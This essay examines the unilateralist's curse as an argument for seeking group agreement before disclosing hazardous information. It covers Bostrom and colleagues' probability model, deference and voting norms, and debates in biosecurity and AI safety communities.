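# The unilateralist's curse as an argument for seeking agreement before disclosure

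## What it means to require agreement before disclosure

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it on their own judgment. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, begin with an invented case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

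Nobody in the story means harm. The scientist who talks wants the same outcome as the colleagues who keep quiet, and the only difference is that this scientist thinks the risk is worth taking. But any member of the group can release the information, however cautious the others are. Some people in biosecurity (the effort to prevent dangerous outbreaks, natural or deliberate) and in AI safety have concluded from cases like this one that nobody should release possibly harmful information until a group has agreed to it. This consensus-before-disclosure norm has versions of very different strength, and an argument for a mild version is easily mistaken for an argument for a strict one.

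### Holders, disclosure and information hazards

A holder is anyone who has the information and could release it. Holders need not know one another or have been entrusted with the information. Bostrom and colleagues recount that until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy let a security elite set policy without public scrutiny. The holders of a technical secret therefore include anyone who can work it out, and a rule requiring agreement cannot restrain people who have never heard of the rule.

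Disclosure is any act that carries the information to someone who lacked it, whether by publication or in a private conversation. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, the thought of a German bomb led him to confide in colleagues, though he published nothing. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project.

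*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom distinguishes detailed data that could let someone do damage, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from general ideas that are dangerous even without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes it is enough to demonstrate that something is possible. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", where the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. For example, a paper that singles out the most potent of many possible weapons shortens an adversary's search.

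The category of information hazards is wide enough to include both the ending of a film and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. People who work on catastrophic risks usually mean something narrower. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a document for newcomers to the field last updated in May 2024, Bakerlee and Alexanian use the term for true information that makes a global biological catastrophe more likely if it falls into the wrong hands.

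Even when something is an information hazard in the narrow sense, secrecy may not be the right response. Bostrom thinks that in many cases it is best to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information may exceed its harms by so much that society still spreads too little of it. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Someone still has to weigh the harm against the benefit, and a consensus-before-disclosure norm is a proposal about who should do that.

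Most secrecy does not depend on the unilateralist's curse. Governments classify weapon designs to deny them to enemies, and firms guard methods from competitors. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously in Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, described policy, communications and legal staff combing through the company's research papers for unflattering implications. These practices would be equally justified or unjustified if only one person held the information. The curse applies where several people could each release something and disagree about whether that would do good. On this argument, the person who favours release should take the others' reluctance as a warning about their own judgment. Someone who cites the curse without pointing to other holders, or to any disagreement among them, is arguing for secrecy on some other ground.

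### From thinking twice to waiting for everyone

Under the mildest version of the norm, holders only have to think twice before releasing anything. A holder considers why other people who could have released the information have not, and goes ahead only if the release still looks good by a wider margin than usual. That margin is the holder's action threshold. In the 2016 paper's probability model, this threshold rises with the number of other holders. Thinking twice requires no contact, so it is possible for a holder in Rotblat's position, who suspects that others know but has no idea who they are.

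A somewhat stronger version asks the holder to consult someone. Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend checking with others, ideally senior people in biosecurity, before publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon on catastrophic biological risks. They point out that even if twenty-four people have each thought of a hazard and kept it to themselves, the twenty-fifth can still spread it irreversibly. But the adviser has no veto, so the holder may still publish after hearing objections.

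Asking for advice about a secret means telling somebody part of it. Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing the information may be the very act in dispute. To limit what leaks, Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people who contact them to leave out the sensitive details and arrange a more secure conversation if one proves necessary. The drawback is that the first round of advice comes from someone who does not yet know what the hazard is.

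A stricter requirement is to defer to a majority. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, retells the HIV story and advises readers to hold back from acting alone when most of their field would disagree. The group may take an actual vote, or the holder may have to guess how one would go. If the majority opposes disclosure, the holder must stay silent, even if quite sure that the majority is wrong. The outcome can therefore depend on whose views count. 80,000 Hours counts the holder's field. Bostrom and colleagues first describe a vote among the people capable of acting, usually a much smaller group, and leave open whether it should extend to everyone the act would affect.

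The strictest requirement is that holders wait until nobody objects. Each member of the group then has a veto and can stop a release that all the others favour. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have this power over its resolutions. Bostrom and colleagues call such blocking "spoiling" and treat it as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic person now decides.

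People who appeal to the curse often want less than the unanimity that the word "consensus" suggests. The EA Wiki, a reference work that effective altruists maintain, offers three ways to avoid the curse: a group decision procedure, deliberation with others before acting, and a norm of deferring to the rest of the group. It does not rank them, although people who defer to the group give up the right to go ahead, which they would keep if they only deliberated with others.

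The difference is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose ten scientists know about the HIV discovery. In the original story one of them wants to publish, and in the reverse case nine do.

| Version of the norm | Who decides | One of ten wants to publish | Nine of ten want to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think twice | Each holder | The discovery comes out unless that one reconsiders | It comes out unless all nine reconsider |
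| Consult someone | Each holder, after hearing advice | It comes out unless the advice changes that one mind | It comes out unless advice changes all nine minds |
| Defer to a majority | More than half the group | It stays secret | It comes out |
| Wait until nobody objects | Any single objector | It stays secret | It stays secret |

The biggest change is from a duty to consult to a duty to defer, because deferring moves the decision from the individual to the group. If the scientist in the 2016 story had already heard the colleagues' worries, a duty to consult would have changed nothing, so anyone who thinks the discovery should have stayed secret needs at least a duty to defer. The story gives no reason to require unanimity, since a majority rule would have kept the secret just as well. The two rules give different results only in the reverse case, where requiring unanimity lets one worried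 scientist block nine colleagues who think publication would help the world prepare.

### The communities that took up the argument

Much of the discussion of these norms has taken place in two overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing most good. It began, in Transformer's account, as a small community occupied with things like malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and it now steers tens of billions of dollars in grants and counts existential risk from AI among its main concerns. It is a minor presence in global health and a dominant one in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to the movement that was formerly called Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. (It is also the main funder of Transformer.)

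The rationalist community consists of the people and organisations around LessWrong, a discussion website where many AI alignment researchers post their findings. Alignment is the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), an outsider with many friends in the community, traces it to a blog from 2006 or 2007 and describes its growth into a network of institutions large enough to shape the future of AI. Rao groups rationalists and effective altruists as "the EA formation". The two are not identical, but they share forums and many friendships. Transformer reports that some researchers in these circles live with, date and socialise online with one another exclusively.

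That closeness makes consultation easy, because a worried researcher can message someone who will understand the question. It probably also makes a shared mistake harder to catch, since the people who answer will tend to have read the same things and depend on the same funders.

People in these communities fear leaks more than most scientists do because they expect some future technologies to be capable of killing a large part of humanity. Retracting a paper cannot make readers forget a correct result. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for acts that people can undo. The danger of a disclosure can also grow after the event. In an essay on information hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give the example of the smallpox genome, which was not especially dangerous to put online when nobody could print an organism from its sequence. By the time DNA synthesis became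 cheap, the sequence was widely available.

Bakerlee and Alexanian roughly estimate how much an early leak adds to risk, using an example they call contrived. They imagine a new bioweapon design that others will inevitably rediscover and discuss widely in ten years. Over a thirty-year period, releasing it today increases exposure from twenty years to thirty, or by half. If the design would otherwise carry a 5% chance of catastrophe over the period, the chance rises to 7.5%, which matches the increase of 2.5 percentage points that they report. Their wording, however, makes the 5% a share of all catastrophic biological risk, and on that reading the total risk grows by only one fortieth. Since the design becomes public either way, staying silent gains ten years, which are worth most if somebody uses them to prepare.

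The disagreement starts with preparation, because people usually have to talk about a threat to prepare for it. Defenders of the norm say that when enough people can each release information, one of them will eventually misjudge it, even with good intentions, and nobody can take it back. Critics reply that the norm makes dissent look reckless, because anyone who disagrees with the group becomes the danger the norm is meant to contain. They say this feeds the charge that AI safety circles are insular.

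Some testimony supports the critics. A 2020 LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, observes that people on the site mention the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting, and argues that people already defer too much. Crawford and colleagues, who take the hazards of biology seriously, complain that a cry of "Info hazard!" ends discussion by fiat, because the person who raises it can refuse to give reasons on the ground that the reasons are hazardous too. The evidence that a norm of silence makes the field insular is weaker. Transformer attributes the insularity to concentrated funding, close personal ties and a habit of bypassing peer review, and does not mention the curse. It also describes a field that posts much of its work publicly online, so a norm of silence can explain at most part of the insularity.

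Crawford and colleagues also describe a case in which early discussion made research safer. In the early 1970s a graduate student told other students that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. The biologist Robert Pollack then reminded her supervisor, Paul Berg, that this virus caused tumours in small animals and made human cells in culture look like tumour cells. The laboratory had not fully thought through the danger until then. Crawford and colleagues treat the episode as evidence against secrecy, but it could also support the milder norms. The student told a few colleagues about the plan before the laboratory carried it out, which is close to what a duty to consult would have required.

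## Why the most optimistic person decides, 2012 to 2016

The scientist who leaks the HIV discovery need not be more careless than the others. Bostrom and colleagues compare the leak to the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill in one stretch of seabed. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much is there, so each company has to estimate. The estimates may be right on average, but the highest is usually too high, and the company that made it wins. A company that ignores this will tend to pay more than the oil is worth. More bidders make the problem worse, because the highest of many estimates tends to be further above the truth.

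In a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can carry out or block an action, whatever the others think. The person with the most optimistic estimate decides whether information is released, just as the most optimistic bidder decides an auction, even though the bidder wants a profit and the person holding the information wants to serve the common good.

### The chance that somebody gets it wrong

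Let V be the true value of a release, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. No holder knows V. Each sees V plus a random error, and releases the information if the sum is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. When V is negative, a holder stays silent if the error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which happens with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N holders stay silent with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that somebody makes the harmful release is therefore

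1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single holder stays silent with probability F(1) = 0.841, and so makes the harmful release 15.9% of the time. The table shows how the probability of release changes as the number of holders grows, both for this harmful release and for a beneficial one with V = +1.

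| Holders | Average of the highest error | Harmful release happens | Beneficial release never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82.2% | practically 0% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk passes 50% with four holders, but it is just under 50% with four and passes it with the fifth. The last two columns differ so much because one holder's mistake is enough to cause a harmful release, whereas a beneficial release fails to happen only if every holder is too pessimistic. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2013 working paper that preceded the 2016 article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove that the risk of a harmful release approaches certainty as holders are added, unless the release is so bad that nobody could ever misjudge it by enough to go ahead.

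The curse is therefore mainly a problem for releases that are hard to judge. With five holders, somebody makes the harmful release 84% of the time if V = −0.5, but only 11% of the time if V = −2. The average loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is 0.42 when V = −0.5, 0.58 when V = −1, and 0.22 when V = −2. Well-meaning people don't make releases that are obviously catastrophic. In the model, they make catastrophic releases when their errors are as large as the stakes, which is plausible for events so rare that nobody has data on them.

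### The same people as a jury

Groups can judge well when they decide by majority vote. According to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In the example with V = −1, each holder is right 84.1% of the time. A majority of five would approve the harmful release only 3.1% of the time, and a majority of eleven 0.4% of the time. When any one holder can release the information, the harmful release happens 57.8% of the time with five holders and 85.0% of the time with eleven.

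Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. When five people decide by majority vote whether to disclose something, the middle estimate of the value of disclosure decides, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. When any one of the same five people, with the same information, can disclose it alone, the highest estimate decides, and its expected error grows with the size of the group.

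### What a holder can work out alone

A sensible bidder allows for the winner's curse by bidding less than their estimate suggests, which economists call bid shading. The bidder works out what the oil is worth on the assumption that this bid wins, since winning means that everyone else probably guessed lower.

A holder can reason in the same way. If somebody else is going to release the information anyway, the holder's choice changes nothing. That choice matters only when nobody else would release it, so the holder should judge the release on that assumption and treat the others' reluctance as a warning.

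Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people. They assume that V comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so before looking at the evidence a holder thinks good and bad releases are equally likely. The errors are independent and also have variance 1. All the holders know these facts and how many holders there are, and each releases the information only if their estimate is above a shared threshold T. A lone holder should set T at zero. Two holders should set it at 0.54, and four at about 1, which is one standard deviation above the lone holder's threshold.

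The figure for two holders follows from requiring that a holder whose estimate is exactly T has nothing to gain or lose by releasing. The release must therefore be worth zero on average when that holder's estimate is T and the other holder's estimate, y, is below T.

With the two estimates T and y, the best guess at V is (T + y)/3, because the initial expectation of zero counts for as much as one estimate. For this to average zero, y must average −T. A holder who has seen only T expects V to be T/2, with a variance of 1/2. The other holder's error adds a variance of 1, so y has mean T/2 and variance 3/2, which is a standard deviation of about 1.22. Knowing that y is below T cuts off the top of this bell curve and lowers its mean to

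T/2 − 1.22 × φ(a)/Φ(a), with a = T/2.45.

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area under it to the left of a. Setting the mean equal to −T gives

1.5T = 1.22 × φ(a)/Φ(a),

and at T = 0.54 both sides come to 0.81.

This much caution prevents most harmful releases. With four holders and V = −1, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance of release from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also blocks fairly few beneficial releases. When V = +1, the information still comes out 93.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% if everyone acts on their estimate alone.

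The result supports caution, but it doesn't create a duty to ask permission, and it sometimes supports acting against the other holder's judgment. Suppose one of two holders has an estimate of 1 and knows only that the other's estimate, y, fell below 0.54. On average the release is still worth about 0.18, so the first holder should go ahead, although a duty to defer to the other would forbid it. A conversation could change that by revealing how strongly the other objects. If y turned out to be below −1, the expected value of release, (1 + y)/3, would be negative and the first holder should stay silent. The model therefore supports talking when holders can do so safely, because they would learn from it, but it doesn't support giving the other holder a veto.

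Talking can also make each estimate more accurate. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, gives the example of ten organisations that each misjudge a harmful initiative 10% of the time. All ten judge it correctly only about 35% of the time. If criticism from inside and outside each organisation cut the error rate to 3%, that figure would rise to about 74%, and each organisation would still be free to act.

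### Caution when everyone else is cautious

The right threshold also depends on how the other holders behave. If the second holder releases anything with an estimate above zero, the first should raise the threshold from 0.54 to about 0.84, because when someone so ready to publish declines, that is stronger evidence against release. If the second holder would never publish anything, their silence is no evidence, and the first should use a threshold of zero. In a community where people already keep quiet out of habit, their silence is weaker evidence that releasing would be a mistake.

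It is stable for everyone to use the best shared threshold. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), a short report written while the main paper was in preparation, proves a general version of this for people who want the same outcome, are equally likely to see any given evidence and cannot communicate. If they all follow the best rule they could share, none of them can improve the expected result by switching to another rule, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. The proof works because a change of rule by one person out of N has the same effect on the expected result as everyone making one Nth of that change. If no small change made by everyone would help, neither would a change made by one person.

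The best shared rule may involve chance. The 2013 working paper gives the example of holders who each see a green or a red light, where green means "release" and is right only 75% of the time. Nobody can wait for a stronger green light, so the only way to be more cautious is to act on green only some of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post that applies a game-theoretic analysis of juries to the HIV story, explains why no simpler rule works. A holder who sees green might reason that the choice matters only if nobody else publishes, that the others must then have seen red, and that it is better to keep quiet. But if everybody reasons this way, they all keep quiet whatever they saw, so their silence is no longer a sign that they saw red, and the holder has reason to trust the green light after all.

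The solution is for each holder who sees a green signal to publish with some probability between zero and one. For fifteen holders, with signals that are right 75% of the time and equal losses from either kind of mistake, that probability is about 15%. A harmful release then happens about 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if everyone who saw green published. But beneficial information stays secret about 18% of the time. If good and bad releases are equally common, the group makes the wrong choice in 30% of cases, compared with 25% for a single holder deciding alone.

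So perfect reasoning does not always remove the disadvantage of having many people who can act. Armstrong had pointed out in his report that people given different roles might do better than people who all follow one rule. In this example, the fifteen would do better to let one of them decide for the group, whichever one it is. This is a reason for some form of coordination, and Bostrom and colleagues went on to propose voting and deference.

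### Whether people make the correction

Bostrom and colleagues thought that real people typically could not do the full calculation. Laboratory auctions suggest that many people do not do even a rough version of it. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reviews experiments in which bidders kept overpaying despite high stakes, public information and moderate experience. Overpaying mostly stopped only among extremely experienced bidders. In a 1989 experiment, construction firm managers who had bid for real contracts did no better than students.

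The mistake is failing to infer what other people know from what they do. Cohen and Li illustrate it with a game in which conditions are good three-quarters of the time. The first player knows whether conditions are good and joins only when they are. The second player must decide whether to join without knowing. The second player's payoff is 1 for joining alongside the first player and −5 for joining alone in bad conditions. Since the first player stays out only when conditions are bad, the second player's average payoff from joining is 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2. A player who makes the mistake correctly expects to be alone a quarter of the time but doesn't connect this with bad conditions. Joining alone in good conditions would have a payoff of −1, so this player values being alone at 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−5) = −2, calculates an average payoff of 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4, and joins.

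*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) describes simulated auctions in which the bidders were language models. As the theory predicts, the winners lost more on average when there were more bidders. Their mean loss was 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

Some studies have also found people reasoning well. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study from 2000 in which jurors' votes reflected the strategic effects of a unanimity rule, and one from 2003 in which firms bid quite rationally in US federal auctions. Both settings may be easier than a decision about a dangerous secret. Firms that bid repeatedly can learn from their losses, but a scientist may face such a decision only once. Seeing what others do may also help. According to *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026), an experiment by Esponda and Vespa found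 that most committee voters did not consider when their own vote would matter, but improved substantially when they saw the other votes first.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the unilateralist's curse itself in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were games with members of the public. In one game, as described in Baldava's simulation *Unilateralist*, a reward was in one of two boxes, and the group would open box A unless at least one member chose box B. Each member received a private clue with a stated chance of being correct.

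Lewis and colleagues found that people usually acted too readily. They often imposed a decision on the group when their own information made acting look only slightly better, even though others might have known more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to act when acting looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Some of the secrets that worry biosecurity researchers meet these conditions, so the bias there may be smaller than the simple model predicts. Overall, though, the experiments support the claim that people need to be more cautious than they naturally are.

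### Where the assumptions fail

The figure of 57.8% for five holders assumes independent errors, but in a close-knit field people will share some mistakes. If the correlation between any two holders' errors is 0.5, the chance of a harmful release falls to about 41% with five holders, and from 82% to about 54% with ten. If the errors are identical, the chance is 15.9% for any number of holders, because they are either all wrong or all right. Correlation also reduces the appropriate correction, because a colleague who shares your mistakes is less useful as a check on them. With a correlation of 0.5, the best threshold for two holders is about 0.39 instead of 0.54.

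Correlations this large occur, at least among machines. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 judgments from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated that the correlation between the models' underlying errors averaged about 0.6 among openly available models from different families, and was often close to 1 between repeated answers from the same model.

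Shared errors also weaken Condorcet's theorem. The 2013 working paper cites research showing that majority voting can still work when voters' errors are somewhat correlated. Li and Hai show that under their model any positive correlation leaves a risk of error that adding voters cannot remove. When V = −1 and the correlation is 0.5, a majority vote among infinitely many people would still approve the harmful release 7.9% of the time, because the shared error remains after the private errors cancel out. A close-knit community is therefore less exposed to the curse than the simple formula implies, but it also gains less from voting.

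The model also assumes that the holders all want the same thing. If a rival company keeps a discovery secret to protect its profits, its silence is poor evidence that publication would harm the public. People who share a goal may still differ in how much risk they will accept, so the boldest person may act without having misjudged anything. Both situations can end badly, but a holder cannot correct for them just by allowing for overoptimism.

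Estimates may also be biased. If every holder overrates the release by half a standard deviation, the chance of a harmful release when V = −1 rises to 31% with one holder and 84% with five. According to the working paper, this optimism is a separate problem from the curse, since it would mislead even a lone holder. Underrating every release by one standard deviation leads to the same decisions as having unbiased estimates and a threshold of 1. Four holders who are all that pessimistic are already as cautious as the model recommends, and a further correction would make them withhold too much. By contrast, according to the essay on digital minds, people tend to overrate ideas they came up with themselves. Without knowing which bias is stronger in a field, nobody can say whether its members need more caution or less.

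Other people's inaction is evidence only if they could have acted. If a thousand thoughtful people each have a button that would make every mosquito disappear, and none of them has pressed it, anyone about to press it should wonder what the other 999 have noticed. If only one person has the button, nobody else's inaction is informative, and any case for caution has to rest on something other than the curse. Between these extremes, someone who holds information has to guess how many people have it, how many seriously considered releasing it, and how many decided against it. According to the working paper, uncertainty about the number of holders makes the calculation far more complex.

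Finally, one person's decision must be enough to cause the harm. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument but questioned how often it matters in practice. For example, a researcher searching for malaria drugs by computer may find a promising molecule that the software also flags for possible side effects. Armstrong thought the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even though many competitors are running similar searches, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such dangers. Markets likewise gain from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, although most of those ideas fail.

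Armstrong concluded that the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with extreme but unlikely disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. One example was research that made flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, methods designed for ordinary research. Armstrong thought that future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, would belong in all three categories.

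## The principle of conformity and its authors' doubts, 2013 to 2016

Bostrom and colleagues call their remedy the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone in a unilateralist situation who is acting for the common good should become less likely to carry out or block the action alone, by an amount expected in advance to "lift the curse". A policy lifts the curse if one should expect it, when followed by everyone in these situations, to remove any surplus or shortage of actions that the curse would otherwise cause.

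Despite its name, the principle of conformity doesn't require anyone to agree with the majority, and people may still act alone. A holder who raises their threshold for acting to account for the other holders, and then publishes because the release still looks good enough, has followed the principle. It also applies to people who can block a release, who should be slower to object. Because the principle concerns what the holder could expect beforehand, a bad outcome doesn't prove that the holder violated it.

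### Sharing reasons, adjusting estimates and deferring

The holders can start by sharing their data and reasoning, in the hope of agreeing. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions must reach the same conclusion once their views are common knowledge. If two scientists still disagree about the HIV discovery after a full discussion, at least one of those conditions was not met. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people start from the same assumptions, and note that disagreements often persist after thorough briefings. Sandberg, answering a question about the paper on a public mailing list in December 2012, agreed that human minds cannot reason like Aumann's ideal agents, but expected that competent people who talk to each other would do much better than people who act on first impressions.

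People who hold the same information but cannot talk to each other can adjust their estimates or, with the same effect, raise their threshold for acting. But this requires measuring everything at stake, including lives saved and weapons enabled, on a single scale, which Bostrom and colleagues think people can rarely do.

Under the remaining option, which they call moral deference, holders keep their opinions but let the group decide. A scientist may still believe that publishing would save lives, and tell colleagues so, but stay silent in public because the group has decided against publishing. Their slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

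Bostrom and colleagues argue that several moral theories could support obeying a decision one believes to be wrong, odd as that may seem. Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, and a rule against acting alone could be among those rules. People with other moral views could use the same rule as a practical guide to serving the common good. In a note to the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. Raz thought that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people do what they have reason to do more reliably by following it than by judging each case themselves.

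### Letting the tallest person decide

Deference can help even when the person who decides has no special wisdom. Bostrom and colleagues describe a rule under which the tallest person able to act does so if they think the action worthwhile, and nobody else acts. Since height is unrelated to opinions of the HIV discovery, the tallest holder is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Over many decisions the tallest holder's errors balance out, unlike those of the most optimistic holder.

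Using an arbitrarily chosen decider removes the bias, but the decider still makes mistakes. The table compares several rules for five holders. Like the threshold calculation, it assumes that the holders make independent errors and that good and bad releases are equally common. The second column gives the average result as a share of what the holders would achieve if they knew the true value of every release.

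| How five holders decide | Share of the best possible result | Harmful release happens (V = −1) | Beneficial release never happens (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 53% | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Everyone must agree | 53% | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| The tallest decides | 71% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Each uses the best shared threshold | 83% | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| They pool their estimates | 91% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

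Sandberg had ranked the options in the same order in a 2012 message, with rougher figures. He advised the holders to talk and decide jointly if possible, and otherwise to work out what a rational person in the same position would do. If that was too complicated, they should pick one of themselves at random to decide. Deferring to a real or imagined group consensus came last. The 2016 article does not rank the options. Bostrom and colleagues write that the best choice depends on the people, how well they can communicate, and their existing laws and customs.

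They also admit that the tallest-decides rule gives no protection against the tallest person's own biases, and that hardly anyone would accept it. The holders can follow the rule without talking to each other, but each must know whether any of the others is taller. A scientist who cannot identify the other holders has no way to find out.

### Why the principle does not require unanimity

Letting any one of five people release the information achieves 53% of the best possible result, and so does letting any one of them block it. These are the two worst results in the table. Armstrong observed in 2012 that a unanimity rule has the same problem in reverse. In this model, a group that requires everyone's consent to avoid the curse therefore gains nothing, because it publishes too little instead of too much.

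Bostrom and colleagues do not recommend unanimity anywhere in the article. They come closest when they cite the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, whose terms American microbiologists settled by consensus, but they immediately offer voting as another approach. Under the principle of conformity, members of a group that already has a unanimity rule should be reluctant to use their veto. In the five-person model, each member should consent unless their own estimate is below about −1.13, which means agreeing to many releases that look mildly harmful to them.

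Unanimity could still be reasonable if a wrong release would do far more damage than a wrong refusal. But that argument depends on the stakes rather than the unilateralist's curse, and it would apply just as well to a single person deciding alone.

### Existing rules, real votes and imagined votes

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three norms for putting deference into practice. Under the first, people defer to existing laws or customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. Their example comes from scientific publishing. In 2001 one team reported a modified mousepox virus that overcame genetic resistance to the disease, and in 2002 another reported making poliovirus chemically, without a natural virus to copy. Some people thought these papers could help weapon-makers. A group of journals then agreed to screen submissions for information especially easy to misuse and to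 take outside advice on the papers they flagged. The agreement had no legal force, but it moved some decisions away from individual authors and editors.

Existing rules have the advantage that many people already accept them, but their reach is limited. If one country forbids publication and another allows it, the most permissive country decides, so the curse recurs among governments. The authors also warn in the article, but not in the working paper, that an existing procedure may itself be biased.

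Norm (2) is to promote a majority vote among the people able to act, to accept the result, and to encourage others to accept it. A vote can cancel out random errors, as well as some of the voters' biases if they do not all share them. But the voters have to find one another and communicate.

Norm (3) is for people who cannot do that. Each holder imagines the vote and acts only if they think a majority of those able to act would be in favour. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. They still expect this norm to help somewhat, provided the most optimistic holders realise they are unusually optimistic.

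That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In the paper's model, a holder with an estimate of 0.3 and no other evidence should expect the other holders' estimates to average 0.15. Because that is above zero, the holder predicts a majority in favour and publishes, as they would have without the norm. Imagining a vote restrains people only if they have evidence of the others' views beyond their own estimate. A long silence among many people who have clearly considered publishing would be such evidence.

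The authors do not commit themselves to these three norms. They expect the best rule to be a combination, and mention that majority voting has well-known problems, which might be a reason to count votes another way.

### Who gets a vote

Both voting norms limit the vote to people capable of acting. Bostrom and colleagues test this with a case in which three people could take an action and two of them favour it, but it would affect millions of others, nearly all of whom think it harmful. The three would approve the action by majority vote. It seems fairer to ask everyone affected, or at least to imagine asking them. The vote could also include anyone competent to judge the question, whether or not they could act on the answer.

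Counting only the votes of people able to act can also bias the result. If a laboratory decides that knowing how to make viruses airborne is too dangerous and never acquires the knowledge, it gets no vote, even though a laboratory that saw less danger and did the work gets one. People who liked the idea from the start are then overrepresented among the voters.

There is also a case for excluding some of those able to act. In another of the authors' examples, five nations could each cool the planet, and four agree to accept the result of a vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Its vote would influence the others' choices without limiting its own, and excluding it might encourage nations to accept the results of such votes.

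Bostrom and colleagues leave the matter open. They point out that in many cases the people who can act are at least fairly easy to identify. This is plausible for nations with geoengineering programmes, but much less so for people who could reveal a secret. The governments that knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, for example, would not have thought to include the staff of *The Progressive*.

### Consulting people about a secret

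Everyone who hears a secret during a consultation becomes another holder, so the risk of release depends on whether they all follow a group decision. Suppose one scientist holds a harmful secret with V = −1, and the errors are as before. Deciding alone, the scientist releases it 15.9% of the time. If the scientist tells four colleagues and all five accept a majority vote, the chance of release falls to 3.1%. If each of the five instead acts on their own estimate, it rises to 57.8%.

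A careful holder would therefore ask people to accept the group's decision before telling them what it concerns. The case of the fifth nation applies even more strongly here, because telling an uncommitted colleague how to make HIV airborne gives that colleague the power to publish, whereas letting an uncommitted nation vote gives it no new power to cool the planet. Consulting people who already know the secret adds no holders, but finding them without dropping hints may be hard.

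In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider how to take outsiders' views into account. Suppose that only a few HIV experts know how to make the virus airborne. They cannot properly ask the public whether to publish, because voters would need to know the content to judge it, and telling them would already disclose it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts instead imagine that the outsiders know the secret, and ask whether a majority of these informed outsiders would vote to release it in the actual world, where few people know it. This protects the secret, but the outsiders' votes are only the experts' guesses. If the experts are too optimistic about publication, the public they imagine will probably be too optimistic as well.

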